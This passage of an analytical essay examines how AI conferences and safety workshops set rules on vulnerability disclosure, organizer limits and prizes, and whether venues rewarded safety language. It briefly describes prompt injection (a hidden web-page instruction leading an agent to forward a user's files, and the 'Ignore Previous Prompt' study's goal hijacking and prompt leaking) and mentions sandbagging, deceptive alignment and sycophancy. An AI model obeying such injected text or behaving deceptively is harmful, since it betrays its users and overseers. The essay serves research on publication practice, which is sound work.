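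The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has a firmer rule, which gives authors a deadline for reporting vulnerabilities to the makers of affected systems.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a hidden instruction on a web page can make a commercial agent forward its user's files. To submit this work to the security conference, the researcher has to contact the company by a fixed date. For an ICLR submission, the researcher acknowledges the code of ethics and decides whether to add an ethics statement. ICLR's guidance on these statements sets no deadline for contacting the company, although a reviewer could still object that the researcher had acted irresponsibly.

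Timing matters more at ICLR because it reviews papers in the open. Reviews become public about six weeks after the submission deadline, and anyone with an account can then comment. Papers withdrawn after the deadline stay public with the authors' names attached, so a researcher who realizes by then that a paper would help attackers cannot remove it.

Attack code raises a similar difficulty. ICLR encourages all authors to submit code so that others can check their results. It suggests three ways to do this anonymously, two of which make the code public along with the paper. The third is to post a link that only reviewers and area chairs can see. This would suit code for a working attack, although ICLR presents it as a way to protect anonymity. The guidance on ethics statements does not cover how to handle attack code or harmful examples, such as prompts that reliably break a model's safety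 training, so authors have to decide for themselves what to leave out.

In AI safety research, the security rule would work best when one company makes the vulnerable system and can repair it. If a jailbreak works on many models, authors may have to notify dozens of companies. And once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot repair their copies. Advance notice is still useful in these cases, but authors would also need guidance on how much detail to publish.

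ICLR also limits each author to one paper on which no author qualifies as a reviewer. To qualify, a person needs an accepted publication at a listed conference or journal. The list covers machine learning, language, vision, robotics and general AI. It does not include the four main security conferences, SaTML, or the AI ethics conferences FAccT and AIES.

A team of experienced security researchers who have never published at a listed venue therefore counts as new to the field. The team can avoid the limit by adding a qualified co-author, and the chairs can grant exceptions to the reviewing requirement. ICLR introduced the quota to control the number of submissions, and it invites researchers to suggest missing venues. But the rule makes it harder for people from neighbouring fields to submit several papers, and it excludes some of the researchers best qualified to review work on attacks or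 social harms.

### Rules for workshop organizers

In 2026 NeurIPS limited each workshop to eight organizers and each person to two proposals. ICLR had already set both limits for its 2026 workshops, whose proposals were due in October 2025. It also limited each speaker to two proposals, as Araujo and colleagues explain. The speaker limit formalizes the chairs' aim of keeping the same people from appearing repeatedly across the programme.

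These rules affect attempts to bring research communities together, although they were not designed for safety workshops. SoLaR had 12 organizers in both 2023 and 2024, and would have to drop four to meet the limit of eight in the 2026 rules. *Agents in the Wild* had exactly eight organizers at ICLR. A smaller team can still include several fields, but each place given to one field leaves fewer for the others.

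The limits apply to each conference separately, so *Agents in the Wild* was able to meet at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS within a year. They also do little to make a series change its leaders. Araujo and colleagues expect a returning workshop to include people who have not organized it before, but one newcomer could satisfy this. Araujo and colleagues also say that belonging to a series neither helps nor hurts a proposal. At ICML, Neu and Paquette decided case by case, sometimes choosing a returning team and sometimes giving a new group the same subject.

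ICLR tightened its workshop rules for 2027. Advisers and student volunteers now count towards the limit of eight organizers, which prevents a team from listing extra people under other titles. Proposals must include an identifier for each speaker and panellist so that the chairs can find recurring names. Each workshop must also nominate at least one mid-career or senior researcher to help review proposals.

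ICLR also advised its 2026 workshop organizers not to add people or change the title after submitting a proposal. Organizers who follow this advice keep the title that reviewers judged and don't add "safety" to it after acceptance.

### Which rules came from safety venues

Safety venues mostly set rules about content and review, while their hosts set most of the rules about conduct. The table separates the two. A dash marks a rule with no compliance figures.

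| Rule | Who introduced it | What is known about compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Papers should engage with the alignment literature | AAAI's alignment track | Some accepted titles have no obvious link to alignment |
| Technical and sociotechnical papers have separate reviewers | SoLaR | The organizers kept the arrangement when they moved to COLM |
| No papers on pre-training or fine-tuning methods | SAGAI | – |
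| At most eight organizers, and two proposals a person | ICLR and NeurIPS, as hosts | Five exceptions at NeurIPS 2026 |
| Organizers may not give talks at their own workshop | ICLR and NeurIPS, as hosts | – |
| Authors must acknowledge a code of ethics | ICLR, as host | – |
| Authors must report vulnerabilities to the makers | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, as host | – |

AAAI's alignment track uses the main conference's submission procedure and changes only the scope and review criteria. A safety workshop at ICLR likewise follows the conference's notification deadline, conflict-of-interest rules and limits on organizers. The host conferences made these choices, not the safety community. SoLaR's separate reviewers are better evidence of what safety workshop organizers wanted, because the host conference did not require them.

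Conferences can more easily enforce rules that they can check by counting. NeurIPS found only five exceptions to its limits on organizers among 477 proposals, although it does not explain how it dealt with them. At ICLR, reviewers checked proposals against the requirements, and the chairs could reject a proposal or cancel an accepted workshop that broke them. For its January 2026 conference, AAAI removed about 6,000 of nearly 29,000 main-track submissions after checking whether they complied with its policies. Conferences cannot check in the same way whether authors warned a company early enough or left out enough detail about an attack, so rules on these points depend on honest authors and attentive reviewers.

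## Whether the venues rewarded safety language

The clearest case of a venue paying for safety language came in 2022, when the organizers of a NeurIPS workshop offered $50,000 in prizes to authors who explained how their research bears on existential risk. Most other rewards were smaller or depended on results, and at least two other explanations fit the rise of safety language about as well as incentives do.

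### How the incentive would work

NeurIPS went from four workshops with a safety-related title in 2022 to eleven in 2026. The incentive argument is that, with more deadlines and fairly light reviewing, an author who can describe a study as safety research has a better chance of getting it accepted somewhere. If so, papers that mention safety should get into these workshops more easily than similar papers that do not.

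Authors also give up little by submitting. In 2024 the Safe Generative AI Workshop was non-archival, and its organizers welcomed papers under review elsewhere, including at ICLR 2025. They planned to announce decisions seven days after the deadline. The same study is therefore likely to appear at several venues, as the one on image jailbreaks apparently did.

The last step is that authors add safety framing, such as a new opening sentence in the abstract. The workshop version of a study should then contain more safety language than the conference version. The gain to an author is roughly:

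gain from framing = (chance of acceptance with it − chance without it) × value of the workshop paper − effort of adding it

Adding safety language takes little effort, so the argument depends mainly on the other two factors. At a broad venue, mentioning safety may barely change the chance of acceptance. ICLR's workshop on trustworthy AI and AAAI's alignment track both accepted papers with no obvious link to safety. If reviewers accept such work anyway, mentioning safety doesn't help it get in. However, these papers may have been accepted because they did mention safety, which can't be determined from their titles.

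Framing matters more where reviewers check little except relevance. The 2025 *Lock-LLM* workshop at NeurIPS gave papers already accepted at the main conference a light review, in which they only had to show a connection to protecting language models. NeurIPS's 2026 guidance against accepting published work should prevent most such submissions.

### What a workshop paper is worth

Most workshop authors get a poster, some conversations, and a CV line that hiring committees value less than a conference paper. A few get a talk or an award. *Lock-LLM* offered more than most NeurIPS workshops by letting authors publish their accepted papers in a Springer volume.

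Workshop acceptance became less useful for review articles and position papers in October 2025. Most AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, often before any review. Its computer science section now takes such papers only after they have completed peer review and been accepted by a journal or conference, according to its announcement, *Attention Authors* (2025). Review at a workshop is generally not enough. 404 Media reported that arXiv made the change because it was receiving so many low-effort papers written with AI, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies".

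The rule affects people who argue for a position at a safety workshop, such as that developers should let outsiders audit their models, but not people who report experiments. Position papers probably gain more from framing than other papers because they have no results to support them. People who write them now have a stronger reason to submit to a conference's position paper track, where the reviewing is more extensive.

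### The 2022 prizes

CAIS's *Machine Learning Safety* workshop offered $100,000, half for the best papers and half for discussing existential risk. Hendrycks, who posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum as Dan H, required authors seeking the second half to explain adequately how their work relates to existential risk from AI and to engage with existing arguments for such risks or with strategies to reduce them.

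A passing mention of extinction would not meet the second condition, but authors could use a template. Three months before the deadline, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) had offered "X-Risk Sheets" for adding this kind of analysis to a paper. The analysis could be an appendix, so the money was generous for the work involved. If 50 papers had competed, it would have averaged $1,000 per paper.

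An analysis of this kind can accompany research on a very different subject. The ML Safety Newsletter describes a paper from the main NeurIPS programme that same year, on predicting how people will feel when they watch a video. The paper presents more than 80,000 videos labelled by the emotions they cause, and an appendix discusses how the work bears on risks from advanced AI. The connection is reasonable, since a recommender system optimised for clicks may harm its users. But Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote the paper, so it is not evidence that the practice had spread beyond the people promoting it.

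Two papers that won best paper awards used safety language differently. One was *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), an early study of prompt injection. It showed that simple handwritten inputs could make the language model GPT-3 abandon its instructions and print the attacker's text (goal hijacking) or reveal those instructions (prompt leaking).

Perez and Ribeiro called their software a "prosaic alignment framework", meaning one for aligning AI built with today's methods. They wrote that attackers could "misalign" GPT-3 and create "long-tail risks". The topic didn't require alignment vocabulary, since researchers at AISec two years later presented prompt injection only as an attack. But Perez and Ribeiro's abstract does not mention extinction, and the first problem it raises is the use of GPT-3 in products for customers. Their wording could reflect an interest in alignment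 as easily as an interest in the prize.

The other winning paper needed no reframing because it was about side effects in reinforcement learning, a standard safety problem in which a system does its task but damages something else on the way. According to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*, Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate used measures of an agent's impact to prevent side effects while still letting it finish the task. The prize rewarded an interest the group already had. Skalse had co-written a well-known 2019 paper on models that acquire goals of their own during training, and in 2024 Griffin and Abate published work on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

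The offer seems to have had little lasting effect on what workshops asked for. Later organizers hardly mentioned existential risk in their calls, and the awards they announced were mostly for whole papers. The *Safe Generative AI* organizers planned one to three best paper awards, and *Lock-LLM* had a best paper and a runner-up.

### Other prizes and sponsors

The workshop was one of several sources of prize money for safety research. The table lists the announced amounts, mostly from a 2022 issue of the ML Safety Newsletter. The last row comes from CAIS.

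| Prize | Amount | What entrants had to do |
|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning Safety* workshop, best papers | $50,000 | Write a strong paper in the workshop's areas |
| *Machine Learning Safety* workshop, risk analyses | $50,000 | Explain how a paper relates to existential risk |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, NeurIPS 2022 | $50,000 | Detect hidden behaviours in neural networks |
| Uncertainty estimation | $100,000 | Build models that recognize morally ambiguous cases |
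| Inverse Scaling Prize | $250,000 | Find tasks on which larger models do worse |
| Forecasting | $625,000 | Build models that predict world events |
| AI Worldview Prize | $15,000 to $1.5 million a prize | Inform the FTX Future Fund's assumptions about AI |
| SafeBench | $250,000 | Create benchmarks that assess or reduce risks from AI |

Most of these competitions scored entries on performance, such as whether a Trojan detector found the hidden behaviour, so entrants could not win by changing their wording. Only the risk analyses and the worldview prize mainly rewarded written argument, and FTX, the company behind the worldview prize, went bankrupt in November 2022. Competitions scored on performance also attracted many people, with more than 125 teams and 3,400 submissions in the 2023 Trojan competition at NeurIPS, which CAIS helped host.

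Such prizes may still have led researchers to choose safety topics. This differs from relabelling, because a team that spends two months detecting Trojans has done safety research whatever it calls the result.

Smaller events offered money too. PhD students organized the London Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop in November 2022, with cash prizes for the best posters. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risks, paid for the prizes. *Lock-LLM* hosted the TrustAI Rising Star Award, for two senior PhD students or postdocs who had contributed to the trustworthiness, security and responsible use of language models. The winners got a certificate and a ten-minute talk. Applicants had to send a publication list and two letters of recommendation, so adding a few sentences about trust would not have been enough. But the award does give young researchers a reason to describe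 all their work in those terms.

### The "agentic AI" comparison

Organizers also choose words that have little to do with safety because those words are popular. Neu and Paquette found some variation of "agentic AI" in the titles of at least 60 of the 247 workshop proposals (24%) for ICML 2026. Many of these proposals had similar aims and even similar invited speakers. A rise in "trustworthy" or "safety" titles could also come from organizers following the field's interests, without any special reward for safety.

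The ICML figures also suggest that a fashionable title did not help organizers. Eight of the 43 accepted workshops on the published list have "agents" or "agentic" in the title. If all eight were among the 60 agent proposals, the chairs accepted about 13% of those and 19% of the others. Neu and Paquette may have counted more strictly or found more than 60, but either would probably lower the 13%. They say they could accept only a handful of agent workshops to leave room for other subjects. Limits like this weaken the incentive argument, which assumes that popular subjects keep getting more venues.

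The two kinds of title overlap, since both of the accepted ICML titles that include "safety" also include "agents". The term "agentic AI" was popular partly because it was fashionable and partly because companies had begun selling agents that act on a user's behalf.

### Safetywashing

The best-known criticism of safety labels in machine learning is about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, July 2024) warned against presenting improvements in general capability as advances in safety, the practice its title refers to. Many of the researchers behind this warning worked at CAIS, which had paid for risk analyses in 2022, and Hendrycks was the last author.

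The researchers first built a measure of general capability from the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put all the scores on the same scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and each model's value on it was its capabilities score.

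Next they calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed that score, using Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. A value of 100% means the models rank in the same order on safety as on capability. Zero means no relationship, and a negative value means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
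| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, as an alignment test | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on scalable oversight | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
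| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues treated a correlation below 40% as low, though with only 26 models, the difference between 33% and 40% means little. They compared higher correlations with the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, which was 67.5%. This comparison is not quite fair because a single benchmark usually correlates more closely with a combined score than with another single benchmark. The combined score explains 70.8% of the variation, so its typical correlation with the benchmarks it combines is about 84% (the square root of 0.708). By that standard, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and QuALITY still look like capability tests, but Chatbot Arena seems to measure something partly different.

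From these results, Ren and colleagues argued that a company could train a larger model, score better on "alignment" benchmarks, and advertise this as progress on safety. They similarly objected that researchers increasingly used the term "scalable oversight" for methods that improve a model's mathematics. They also criticized Google DeepMind for reporting one part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only as a comparison. They recommended that researchers report how each new safety benchmark correlates with capability, and wanted "safety research" to mean work on goals that researchers can separate empirically from capability.

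That definition is arguably too strict. If larger models make fewer dangerous mistakes, the people who use them are safer, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues would reply that developers will build larger models anyway, so safety researchers should work on what scale does not fix. The disagreement is about whether "safety" covers any improvement in outcomes or only improvements beyond the general trend.

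A correlation across models is also weak evidence about any particular method. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true. Its correlation with accuracy across chat models was 95.5%, but researchers comparing two methods on the same model can still use it to see which one makes the model's confidence more realistic. Similarly, a training method might raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making the model more capable, and the high correlation in the table would not show this.

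The study's measurements are now mainly of historical interest, because the models it tested, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, are far behind current ones. Its criticism also applies less well to some newer safety topics. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how models tend to behave rather than their knowledge, and more capable models did not score better on either. Sandbagging and deceptive alignment, which AISec added to its call in 2026, also concern tendencies. Scalable oversight remains a topic at both AISec and AAAI, so the dispute over that label is still relevant.

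Ren and colleagues show that the word "safety" could cover capability research, as the incentive argument requires. They write that people can exploit unclear terms "intentionally or not". They did not count mislabelled papers, examine why authors used the label, or show how often capability research was labelled as safety at workshops.

### New problems and new funders

Authors may have written more about safety because there were more safety problems to study. The *Safe Generative AI* organizers gave this reason in their description for NeurIPS, citing ChatGPT, AlphaFold and Stable Diffusion as products that had raised significant safety concerns. Perez and Ribeiro could not have studied prompt injection before companies built products that take instructions in ordinary language. If so, safety research should have grown most in subjects that chatbots created. The conference papers on attacks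 and alignment training fit this pattern better than those on interpretability.

A second possibility is that funders and employers began asking for safety research. A British doctoral training centre in "safe and trusted AI", funded by the national research funder UKRI, supported the London poster workshop. A student at such a centre has a reason to describe a thesis as safety research long before choosing a workshop. CAIS has offered $2,000 scholarships to students who find a mentor in the field, and it gives safety researchers free use of a computing cluster, which may be worth far more to a small university group than a poster.

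These examples show that safety funding existed, but not how much of the growth it caused. Evidence about employers would be harder to collect, because a job advertisement may either follow a research trend or start one. Funders also respond to new technology, so funding and new technology are not independent explanations. If chatbots led funders to support safety research, and funded researchers then proposed workshops, then chatbots, funding and workshops all contributed to the papers presented there.

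### A test that could separate the explanations

Researchers could compare the workshop and conference versions of the same study. The problem, the authors and the funding would be the same in both, so a consistent difference in safety language would probably come from the venue. But workshop papers are usually shorter, and authors write them at a different time, which could also change the wording. Studies that went to workshops on other subjects would provide a baseline:

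effect of the safety venue = (workshop − conference, at safety workshops) − (workshop − conference, at other workshops)

Suppose 60% of abstracts at safety workshops mention safety, compared with 45% of the conference versions of the same studies. At other workshops, the figures are 12% and 10%. The effect would be 15 minus 2, or 13 percentage points.

If incentives explain the growth, the effect should be positive. If new problems explain it, the effect should be near zero, since both versions address the same problem. If funders' demands explain it, the effect should also be near zero, but safety language should rise in all of a group's papers after it receives a safety grant. Comparing groups that study the same kind of model, with and without such grants, would help distinguish funding from new problems.

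The 2024 *Safe Generative AI* workshop would be a good place to start comparing safety language in two versions of the same study, because its organizers accepted papers under review at ICLR, where submissions are public. Authors who submitted a study to both within a few weeks had little time to run new experiments. A difference near zero would be harder to interpret, because ICLR has its own subject area for alignment and safety, and authors might have used the same framing in both versions.

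At least one study from the 2022 workshop has a later conference version. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, Rismani and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people in industry about how they manage social and ethical risks, and asked whether two hazard-analysis methods from safety engineering could help. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) cites the version that appeared in 2023 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Both versions have the same title, which ends with "Responsible ML", so the study evidently did not need a different title to enter a safety workshop, though authors change abstracts and introductions more readily than titles.

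A positive effect across many such pairs would not prove that authors were insincere. Researchers normally explain to each audience why a result matters to it, and an author may first notice that a method is useful for safety when writing for a safety workshop. Following authors for a few years after the workshop would help distinguish these cases, since those who had become interested in safety would be more likely to keep working on it.
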